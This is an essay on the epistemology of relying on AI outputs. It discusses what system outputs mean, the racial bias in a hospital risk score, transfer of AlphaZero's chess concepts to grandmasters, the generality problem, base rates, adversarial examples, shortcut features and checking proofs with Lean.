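In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie who applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. The bank tells her the number represents her creditworthiness. She asks what makes it represent that, since the network only does arithmetic on lists of numbers. With different training, the same program might have predicted people's favourite films.

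Her question belongs to metasemantics, the study of what gives words and other signs their meanings. On one well-known theory, words mean what the speaker intends to communicate, but SmartCredit presumably has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever prefer externalist theories, on which meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker. The name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him, whatever the speaker believes about him. Similarly, Cappelen and Dever propose that SmartCredit's outputs can be about credit risk because its programmers trained it on millions of old cases to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given. They think looking for the meaning in the network's computations is as hopeless as looking for a person's meanings in the workings of the brain.

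If they are right, the lesion system's label can mean "malignant" without any feature match. But someone has to argue for output match, because the words on the screen don't establish it. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) stress that a system can print "Lucie is high risk" without its output meaning that Lucie is high risk, since the English words might have some other content.

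### Content that no human language expresses

An AI's output might mean something that no human language can express, which Cappelen and Dever call alien content. Suppose people in some community have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic records into a data-mining system. It identifies a crucial factor and points to several hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of it. The factor may be a disease that nobody has named yet, which would be easy to deal with. Or it may be a cause that cuts across categories such as disease and violence, so that people would struggle even to work out what sort of thing they were looking for.

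The lesion system is different because its label answers a question that doctors asked in their own terms, even though its features have no names. Cappelen and Dever agree that diagnostic and credit systems need familiar contents to serve their purpose. Alien content is more likely when people ask a system to find whatever matters without specifying what that is.

Followers of the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson might object that an interpreter can always translate a speaker, given enough evidence of how the speaker behaves. Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter might recognise that a system sorts things intelligently and still have no category that sorts them the same way. This method of interpretation also starts from a speaker's beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have.

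Another worry is that the idea of alien content is too permissive. Someone could insist that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because in rocks the arrangement of quartz crystals determines meaning. Cappelen and Dever answer with an analogy. A society without money or jobs could still have a recession if barter slowed down, but not merely because everyone needed a haircut. Telling the difference requires knowing what a recession is. Similarly, they suggest asking what content is for, such as explaining and assessing what a system does, and whether the proposed content serves that purpose. The content assigned to the rock explains nothing that the rock does. This answer seems right, but it also means that people can identify alien content only where they can already recognise some purpose it serves. Cappelen and Dever claim only that alien content is possible, not that any existing system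 has it.

### Bridging and integration

If an output had alien content, people could not translate it, because a translation must have the same content as the output. Cappelen and Dever describe two other ways to deal with such an output.

In bridging, people find a human content that corresponds to the alien one closely enough to be useful. The human content may be similar to the alien one, or it may be part of it, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. It may also serve a related function. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, but a listener who takes the word as the report "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters.

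Bridging can weaken warrant, because a system may be less accurate about the human substitute than about the alien category. Suppose that 95% of the patients a system flags have the alien condition, and that 80% of people with the condition have a certain lung disease. If the flagged patients who have the condition are typical of people with it, 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of all flagged patients have both. Some of the 5% flagged in error may also have the lung disease, so a doctor who reads the flag as "lung disease" will be right between 76% and 81% of the time, not 95%.

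In integration, people acquire the alien content themselves. They might introduce a new word, "gloobish", for whatever property makes the system's red light flash, and defer to the system about what it means. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two kinds of deference. Semantic deference is part of the word's meaning, so "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". In metasemantic deference, the system only fixes which property the word stands for. If that property is P, "gloobish" means P, and the system isn't part of the meaning.

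Anyone can achieve semantic deference by announcing a definition, but Cappelen and Dever think it gives people too little. Someone who knows no Greek could announce that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, without getting any closer to understanding the poem. Metasemantic deference would make the content part of human language, much as Burge's patient can think about arthritis by deferring to his doctors. But it is harder to achieve, because deferring to someone may involve thinking they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything. Human deference may also be the wrong way to acquire a machine's contents. If those contents depend on causal contact with the system, people might acquire them by working with it for a while. If they depend on conventions of truthfulness and trust, which an AI system may be unable to take part in, people might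 never acquire them.

Semantic deference is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to rely on the light than Cappelen and Dever suggest. Suppose a hospital gives an antibiotic to many patients, and 70% of those for whom the light flashes recover, compared with 20% of the others. A doctor who has no idea what being gloobish consists in still has a good reason to prescribe the antibiotic when the light flashes, because the doctor understands "recovers" and the hospital's figures connect the light to recovery. But unless the doctor understands the property better, they cannot notice that the light has flashed for the wrong patient or work out what else might help.

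### Treating the output as evidence

The doctor in this example treats the light as evidence, like a thermometer reading, and doesn't need it to mean anything. In their book, Cappelen and Dever call this approach No-Content-Just-Evidence. Their example is StopSignDetector, a network whose light reliably blinks when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. On this view, the blink has no content, but its reliability makes it evidence of a stop sign. Reliabilists should find this attractive because it removes the problem of what the output means.

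Cappelen and Dever doubt that the output of a network trained to recognise stop signs is about stop signs. They say the network responds to some very complicated structural property of photographs, which they call S. Most of the stop signs in the training pictures had S and most of the other things did not, but they question whether S will go with stop signs in new pictures. Two networks with the same training can sort new photographs differently, so they must have picked up different properties. Small changes to an image can also make a network fail, such as adding bits of coloured tape to the sign or a layer of pixels too faint to see. Cappelen and Dever add that those who think the output is about stop signs can't easily call these failures misclassifications, because that assumes the network was supposed to be about stop signs. The failures show only that the network was tracking S.

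Cappelen and Dever say that the known causal link between S and the blink trumps any supposed link between stop signs and the blink. But the first link could be part of the second, if a stop sign gives the photograph property S, which in turn makes the light blink. Their reasoning would also count against every other instrument, since all instruments work through some intermediate property. A mercury thermometer responds directly to the volume of the mercury, but it is still good evidence of the temperature. A supporter of the view also doesn't need a theory of content to call a blink at a bare wall an error, because it is an error relative to the user's purpose of finding stop signs. Cappelen and Dever are right, though, that a score on the training pictures alone gives little reason to expect S and stop signs to keep occurring together. Supporting that expectation requires tests on new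 pictures, including altered ones.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) raises a different difficulty, that people respond to AI outputs as they would to a speaker rather than a thermometer. They tell a chatbot it is wrong, ask about a fact it left out, and count its admission of a mistake as a correction. This is good evidence about how people use chatbots, but nobody argues with the lesion system this way, and people can be wrong to treat something as a speaker.

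Cappelen and Dever end by suggesting that a defence of No-Content-Just-Evidence would have to explain what a system is disposed to detect, what makes it reliable and why that makes its output evidence. They suspect that this explanation would come close to being a theory of content, so that the two approaches would merge. That seems plausible for the purposes of reliance. A supporter of No-Content-Just-Evidence can stop asking what the blink means but still has to say what it is evidence of, because a system is reliable only about particular things. For example, a thermometer may be an excellent guide to the temperature of a room but a poor guide to whether anyone is in it.

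### A score that predicted cost

American hospitals learned from a widely used system that scored patients by risk that an output may not mean what its users take it to mean. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the system's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex health needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. It automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

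The system's stated goal was to predict health needs, but its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that their health differed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

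Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spend an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several likely causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and distrust of medicine that has historical roots. Because of this gap, predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the bias. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

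The score failed at output match because it picked out expensive patients, while its users took it to pick out sick ones. Unfamiliar concepts did not cause the failure, since a doctor would recognise every input the system used: diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions, age, sex and past costs. The system did not use race. Doctors could see extra information about the patients referred to them, but they corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each score level, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each level.

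An overall measure of accuracy would have done little to reveal the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new systems in the same way on different labels: total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. Each system predicted the others' outcomes reasonably well. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the group that the cost predictor ranked as highest-risk, and 26.7% of the group that the chronic-conditions predictor ranked as highest-risk. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. Scores in criminal justice have the same problem when they use rearrest as a proxy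 for reoffending.

An externalist who looks at how the makers trained the system will probably say that the original score meant cost, while one who looks at what they built it for may say that it meant need and was often wrong. A doctor doesn't have to choose between these accounts, because on either one the doctor was not warranted in treating equal scores as a sign of equal need, and a hospital accountant was warranted in using them to forecast spending. For a system with a single score, the user needs to know what the score is a reliable sign of. Output match is the simplest way to ensure this, but a doctor who knew that the score predicted cost could have allowed for the difference between cost and need.

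### Acquiring concepts through language

A hospital can compare one score with several outcomes, but it could not do this for every sentence a chatbot might produce. Nobody has ever tested most of those sentences, so chatbot users largely have to assume that the words have their usual meanings. Cappelen and Dever warn that grammatical English doesn't guarantee this. The philosopher Patrick Butlin suggested in 2021 that a chatbot could nonetheless share human concepts because it uses human language.

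Butlin's example is a medical chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends what to do. He first asks whether it could represent something like a rash. On his view, what a system represents depends on what information it needs to perform its function. This chatbot's function is to identify illnesses, so it needs information about skin and rashes as well as words. To have concepts, it must also be able to recombine them. If it can represent that an ankle is swollen and a calf is red, it must be able to represent that the ankle is red and the calf is swollen. Butlin thinks a useful medical chatbot would need this ability anyway, since patients describe their symptoms in unexpected combinations.

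Butlin still has to show that the chatbot's concept of a rash could be ours. He relies on social externalism, the view that a concept's content depends partly on what the associated word means in the community. Burge explained the arthritis case in this way. Butlin reviews several accounts of how this works and argues that each would apply to chatbots. On one account, people share a concept by letting others correct their use of the word. Suppose a user has a rash where someone drew on their skin with a marker pen, and the chatbot calls the drawing a tattoo. If the user objects and the chatbot changes how it applies the word, it defers as a person would. On another account, a concept gets its content from what it tracks. A chatbot could track headaches by relying on people to mention them, much as someone who can't recognise a bird's call might rely on a friend who can.

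Butlin argues that a chatbot could understand the word "headache" even though it has never had one. Butlin's reason is that people can share a concept while knowing very different things about what it refers to. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, learned English and became an author, and it would be strange to say that she didn't understand the word "red". Some philosophers think that a few concepts, such as pain, require having had the experience. Butlin is sceptical, and argues that even if they are right, a chatbot could understand the words for those concepts.

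Butlin reached a different verdict on GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next word in a text. Because its function concerned words, he concluded that it could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself. His 2021 conclusion does not automatically apply to current chatbots. Developers now train them further to answer questions correctly and complete tasks, and many also process images. On Butlin's account, a system's function depends on the purposes for which it was made or modified, so this extra training could give a chatbot functions that concern skin.

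If the argument works, it establishes output match for many ordinary words. It does not establish feature match, because a concept borrowed through language can come with a very different conception. It also does not establish reliability, because a chatbot that shares the human concept of shingles can still use it to make a wrong diagnosis, as Burge's patient did with arthritis.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

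Butlin describes how machines could acquire human concepts, whereas integration requires people to acquire the machine's concepts. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although it was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

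In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked. AlphaZero's network represents each position it evaluates as a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a list of weights, *v*, that gives the position a score, *v* · *z*. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines from its search, and looked for weights that scored the preferred line higher at each step. Of these, they chose the weights with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and leaves out irrelevant information.

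The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts, keeping only those that were teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept counted as novel if patterns in AlphaZero's games captured it better than patterns in human games did. The novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest.

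Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each studied three or four concepts. They tried a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. In one example, most players would take a pawn to press the attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters never received a name or description for any concept. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept behind the queen move only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

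| Grandmaster | AlphaZero's move found before | AlphaZero's move found after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was small and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned only to look for surprising moves, although players this strong do that already. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to rule this out. Schut and colleagues made that comparison only with the student program, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

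Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn an alien category from examples in this way. The difficulty they raised for StopSignDetector also applies to the grandmasters, because a few puzzles fit many different concepts. A grandmaster may have learned a concept that matches AlphaZero's on these positions but not on others. The new concepts may also not be very alien. The grandmasters found some of them unnatural, but Schut and colleagues describe the new concepts largely as unusual combinations of known ones.

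The experiment gives some hope that feature match can be achieved by teaching people instead of changing the machine. But it does not show that players needed the concepts to rely on AlphaZero. The program's output is a move, which any chess player understands, and its results against strong opponents are evidence that its moves are good. Even after the lessons, the grandmasters found its move in fewer than half of the new puzzles, so a player who wanted the best move in such a position would still do better to use AlphaZero.

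## Whether a good record carries over to the next case

AlphaZero's next game will have the same board and rules as its last one, so its past results are a good guide to how it will play. But a system that classifies lesions may receive its next photograph from a different camera, clinic or kind of patient. If nobody knows which features of the earlier photographs led to the correct labels, it is hard to tell whether the new photograph has them too. Defenders of understanding-based views can therefore argue against relying on a track record alone, and a reliabilist has to explain what else could connect the earlier cases to the next one.

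### The generality problem

Process reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process behind it is. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) argue that this leaves the theory without a definite verdict on any belief. In their example, Smith looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and these events belong to endlessly many types, including forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window pane. Some of these types are much more reliable than others, and nothing in the theory determines which one counts.

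AI outputs raise the same problem, and hospitals can measure it. Suppose a hospital tests a tumour-detection system on 10,000 scans. The system is right about 95.7% of the 9,800 scans from the hospital's main scanner but only 60% of the 200 from a second scanner, which makes it right about 95% of the time overall. Now a scan arrives from the second scanner, and a radiologist believes the system's result. If the relevant type of process is "believing this system", the radiologist's process is right 95% of the time, but if it is "believing this system about scans from the second scanner", the figure is 60%. The overall score does little to reveal this weakness, because the system would still have scored almost 94% if it had been wrong about all 200 of those scans.

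Most people would say that the narrower figure matters here, but always choosing the narrowest type would be absurd, because that type contains only this scan and its success rate is either 0% or 100%. The philosopher James Beebe proposed stopping at the broadest type that no statistically relevant factor divides further. Such factors include the choice of scanner but presumably not the day of the week. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that some factor will nearly always divide a type further, until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. All true beliefs and no false ones would then be justified, so a doctor could never be justified in believing a label that turned out to be wrong.

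Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a principle, instead of picking whichever type gives the intuitive answer in each case. The types it selects must be more reliable where the beliefs are better justified. And it must not rely on a rival theory, for example by declaring that the only relevant types are "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". Everyday types such as sight or memory fail because several apply at once and each is too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Scientific types also fail, because a single act of seeing belongs to several natural kinds. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

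Juan Comesaña later suggested defining the type by the evidence on which the person bases the belief. A radiologist who sees only the word "tumour" has the same evidence whichever scanner produced the image, so the 95% figure applies. A colleague who also knows about the second scanner and takes it into account has different evidence, so the 60% figure applies. The suggestion may not fully satisfy the third condition, because evidence is the central idea of reliabilism's main rival. But it gives sensible results in the scanner case. It also fits the claim in *Defeaters and the generality problem* that someone who keeps a belief despite a defeater is using an unreliable type of process, just as someone who judges by sight in a blizzard is. Learning which scanner produced the image would be such a defeater.

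Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem. Conee replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that the problem is specific to process reliabilism and a few similar theories. Whoever is right, a doctor who wants understanding faces a similar question in practice. Suppose the system reports an irregular border, and the radiologist recognises this as a reason to suspect cancer. The strength of that reason depends on how often irregular borders indicate cancer, which also varies with the type of patient and scanner.

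### What a flag is worth in another clinic

A system's error rates can stay exactly the same when it moves to a new clinic, and its warnings can still become much less trustworthy. Suppose a system flags 90% of malignant lesions (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). What a flag is worth depends on how common cancer is among the people tested, which is its prevalence. The probability that a flagged lesion is malignant is

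(0.90 × prevalence) / (0.90 × prevalence + 0.05 × (1 − prevalence)).

| In 10,000 lesions | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 82% |
| Share of cleared lesions that are malignant | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 94% |

The higher figure might describe a specialist clinic to which family doctors refer suspicious moles, and the lower one a phone app that anyone can use. The system's overall accuracy is about the same in both settings, but a flag from the app is probably wrong. A dermatologist at the clinic can reasonably believe a flag, while someone flagged by the app should see a doctor but should not believe that they have cancer.

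A hospital can correct for this without knowing the system's features. It needs only the two error rates and an estimate of how common the disease is among its own patients. But the correction assumes that the error rates stay constant, and they may not. Patients whom a doctor has referred may have larger, more obvious cancers than people who photograph their own moles at home, and a system may detect the larger cancers more easily.

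### Which cases are alike

A hospital would soon run out of cases if it tried to avoid the generality problem by recording the system's accuracy separately for every kind of case. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient and an image define 1,024 groups, so 10,000 test scans would provide about ten for each. Even if the system made no mistakes in a group of ten, its true error rate there could be as high as 26%, by the calculation that gives the 3/*n* bound for larger samples. Hospitals therefore have to pool cases that seem alike.

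Some reliabilists therefore propose measuring reliability only over cases whose inputs and outputs resemble those of the case at hand. This works well for some real systems. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs were around 99% accurate for white men, but one program's accuracy fell to 65.3% for the group it classified worst. A user could be justified in believing such a program about a photograph of a white man but not about one of a Black woman.

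But any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support two predictions, that emeralds will be green after that date and that they will be blue. Everyone prefers the first, but it is hard to say why. Calling "grue" artificial because its definition mentions a date doesn't help, since someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice the similarities that are useful for prediction.

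Evolution did not shape neural networks, and they can rely on different similarities. In a well-known experiment that Buckner describes, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. A network that had recognised the panda in the original classified the altered picture as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. A picture altered to make a network fail is called an adversarial example. Networks can also fail on ordinary pictures. Michael Alcorn and colleagues found that a network that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

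So a radiologist who thinks a new scan looks like the ones in the test may be wrong about the similarities that matter. This is a serious argument for feature match. To extend a record to a case outside the tested range, someone needs a reason to think the case resembles the earlier ones in the features the system uses. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises the related problem that an instrument's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability. A mercury thermometer might have a perfect record over thousands of readings in heated rooms, but someone would have to know that it contains mercury, which freezes at about −39 °C, to expect it to fail in an Arctic winter.

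The reliabilist's best answer is to keep new cases within the tested range. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the probability that a user forms a true belief with the system's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". If a hospital tests the system on a random sample of its patients and goes on treating the same sort of patients, the accuracy will carry over on average, whatever features the system uses. That is enough for the hospital's purposes, which depend on average accuracy. But a radiologist who knows that a scan came from the second scanner is no longer dealing with a random case, and needs either a test on such scans or some knowledge of what the system responds to.

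### Predictive features that people cannot perceive

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they use genuine information that people cannot perceive. Researchers had first assumed that these examples exploited errors caused by a network fitting accidental noise in its training pictures.

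Their definitions make this claim precise. Suppose a network sorts pictures *x* into two classes, with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* assigns a number to each picture. The feature is useful if that number tends to agree in sign with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than 0,

where E stands for the average over all the pictures the network might receive. It is robustly useful if it remains useful when an adversary makes the most damaging change, δ, from a permitted set of small changes:

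E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ greater than 0.

Suppose the first average is 0.5, and an invisible change to the pixels can always lower it by 0.7. The feature is useful, because it helps classify ordinary pictures. But it isn't robust, because the change lowers the average to −0.2, and the feature then points the wrong way. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network will use any feature that helps, robust or not.

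To show that networks learn such features, they took ordinary photographs and gave each one a new label at random. They then altered each photograph's pixels very slightly until a trained network gave it the new label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these altered photographs alone, and it classified ordinary photographs well, although nearly all its training pictures had looked mislabelled. It couldn't have learned this from the visible features, since the pictures of dogs had labels of every kind, so the useful information must have been in the alterations that people cannot see.

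Eric Wallace objected that the second network may have just copied the first. The first network had learned from correct labels, and the researchers used it to alter the pictures, so its knowledge could have leaked into them. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the imperceptible features could have carried that knowledge. Buckner reports that even sceptics who repeated the experiments largely confirmed the results.

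It is less clear what to conclude about the features themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects the earlier paper's conclusion in its title and describes the features as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some of them respond to small patterns linked to ones that people recognise, and argues that these features may be easier to interpret than they look. Others respond only to quirks of a particular set of pictures. There is also evidence of some overlap with human perception. When Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone asked people to guess which label a computer would give to a strange adversarial picture, the guesses were correct at a rate well above chance.

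These results support both sides. They support reliabilists by showing that a system can be accurate because of features people have no concept for, so requiring feature match could reduce accuracy. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features from the training pictures, networks trained on the edited pictures were harder to fool but somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. The researchers also argue that nobody can add a faithful, humanly meaningful explanation afterwards to a network that relies on fragile features, because an explanation that mentions only visible features leaves out part of what the network used. Developers who want feature match would have to train the network differently from the start.

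However, a system that uses these features can fail on a picture that looks exactly like one it got right. That may matter little in a clinic where nobody tampers with images, but it may matter a great deal where a patient or a company could profit from a false diagnosis. Schmidt and Blatt accept that the possibility of such attacks may require continued robustness tests beyond the standard ones. Many philosophers also hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. A dermatologist might be justified in believing a label that a few different pixels would have reversed, but it is doubtful that she knows the diagnosis.

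### Real patterns, artefacts and shortcuts

A predictive feature that people can't recognise could be a real pattern in the world that only a machine can detect. Buckner thinks it could also be an artefact, a regular pattern produced by the way an instrument processes its input, like the flare from a bright light in a photograph. Artefacts can be useful. As a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed. Similarly, when engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. The overshoot is a good sign of where the jump is but a bad guide to the signal's height there. An artefact can therefore support one inference and undermine another, and people need some idea of its origin to tell which.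 One way to look for artefacts is to train several networks of different designs on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to come from the design of any one, but it could still come from a flaw in the data they share.

Flaws of that sort produce what researchers call the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Researchers traced which parts of the screen affected its moves and found that the flippers hardly mattered. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would have shut down after a few such nudges, so the network's record would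 not have carried over to a real machine.

The test that Rahman and colleagues cite showed that surgical ink is a shortcut of this kind in medical imaging. In a clinic where doctors mark only the lesions that worry them, ink is a sign of cancer, and a network that uses it may have a better record as a result. The ink would no longer indicate cancer if the hospital moved the network to a clinic where nurses mark every lesion before photographing it. If the network did as badly on marked skin there as in that test, it would wrongly flag 542 of every 1,000 harmless lesions, compared with 159 on unmarked skin.

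Boge's main concern is the opposite case, where the network's features hold up everywhere but people can't tell what they are. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem. Boge thinks networks develop "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. These are internal structures that serve as concepts for a particular task but fail outside it. One network, SciNet, learned to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions. Of the three units in its most compressed layer, one tracked the stiffness of the spring in the physicists' equation, another tracked the damping, and the third stayed almost inactive. Researchers could recognise these quantities because they already knew the equation. If a network found the right quantities for a phenomenon nobody had explained, researchers wouldn't know what to compare its units with.

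Boge worries that prediction would then advance faster than scientific understanding. The more urgent problem for warrant is that a network relying on incidental cues, as the horse Clever Hans did, can score as well as one that has learned the task. Researchers could tell the two apart by knowing which features each uses, but they can also do so by testing both in a well-chosen new setting. Clinics differ in how they mark skin with ink, so a network that uses the ink should do worse where the practice is different. If the retinal network detects a difference between male and female eyes, it should do as well in Nairobi as in London, and researchers can check this without knowing what the difference is.

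### Whether named features explain a network's success

Researchers can sometimes find out whether features people can name account for what a network does. Boge describes an experiment by Chang and colleagues, whose network classified simulated particle collisions involving a hypothetical new particle. They adjusted the data so that a quantity physicists already used, such as the particle's mass, no longer helped tell the classes apart. With one version of the particle, removing information about its mass reduced the network to guessing. With another, they also had to remove information about the angles at which electrons and positrons scattered to get the same result. In both cases, quantities physicists could name accounted for the network's success.

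Developers could try something similar with a lesion system by choosing test photographs in which borders, pigment and ink no longer differed between malignant and harmless lesions. If the system did no better than chance on these, its earlier success must have depended on those features or on something closely tied to them. If it still did well, it would be using something that nobody had listed. Physicists could use a theory to choose which quantities to try, but doctors often have no such theory. Even a partial result could be useful, though, because if the system did much worse without ink, testers would know what to test next.

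### Tests at new sites and monitoring

Medicine has methods for finding out whether a result carries over to new patients. Researchers try a drug on a few people, then on many, and keep watching for harm after doctors start prescribing it. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) interprets these methods in reliabilist terms. It interprets the many recent calls for randomised trials of medical AI as implicit recognition that roughly the same standards should apply to these systems.

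A test at a new site can be small if the drop in accuracy it needs to detect is large. Suppose a system is normally 95% accurate, and a hospital checks its results on the first 20 scans from a new scanner. The hospital stops using the system if four or more results are wrong. If the accuracy is still 95%, the hospital will stop by mistake less than 2% of the time. If the accuracy has fallen to 60%, it will stop more than 98% of the time. The hospital can do this without knowing why the new scanner causes errors. Smaller drops are much harder to detect. The hospital would need to check more than 200 scans to distinguish 95% accuracy from 90% with reasonable confidence.

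The world can also change while the hospital and its equipment stay the same. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, many honest people suddenly started buying garden equipment, which programs for detecting card fraud treated as suspicious. Monitoring can catch such changes if somebody eventually learns the right answers. A bank usually finds out which payments were fraudulent, but a skin clinic seldom learns whether the system was right to clear a lesion, so it could follow up a random sample of those patients. It could also check the input images for sudden shifts in brightness or size, which would be a reason to run new tests even before any diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

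Tests and monitoring can therefore do much of what feature match would do, without anyone sharing the system's concepts. But somebody has to think of the change that matters, as with the error-detection argument for understanding-based views. Tests and monitoring also take time, and meanwhile some patients depend on a system that nobody has tested on cases like theirs. When a dermatologist sees the first patient with a rare skin condition, nobody has a record of how the system performs on such patients. If she knew that the system relied on pigment and that the condition changed pigment, she would have a reason to ignore the system's label without waiting for test results.

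### Checking each output

A user does not need a track record when every output is checked independently. Mathematics is the clearest case. If the proof checker Lean has verified every step of an AI system's proof, the theorem is true, regardless of which features the system used to find the proof or how often it failed before.

Suppose a system's attempted proofs are right only once in 100 attempts, and the checker accepts every correct proof but also one incorrect proof in a million. The probability that an accepted proof is correct is

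0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.9999.

The warrant for relying on the proof comes almost entirely from Lean, the proof checker. Durán distinguishes the accuracy of an output from procedural accuracy, meaning whether a system carries out its steps properly. Lean checks the steps of the proof but not the steps the AI system took to find it, so the latter can be completely unlike human reasoning.

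Output match is still essential. The checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. A reader who took the minus sign in its usual sense could misunderstand a theorem that Lean had checked correctly. Mathematicians therefore need to understand the statement and the definitions it uses, though they don't need to follow the proof.

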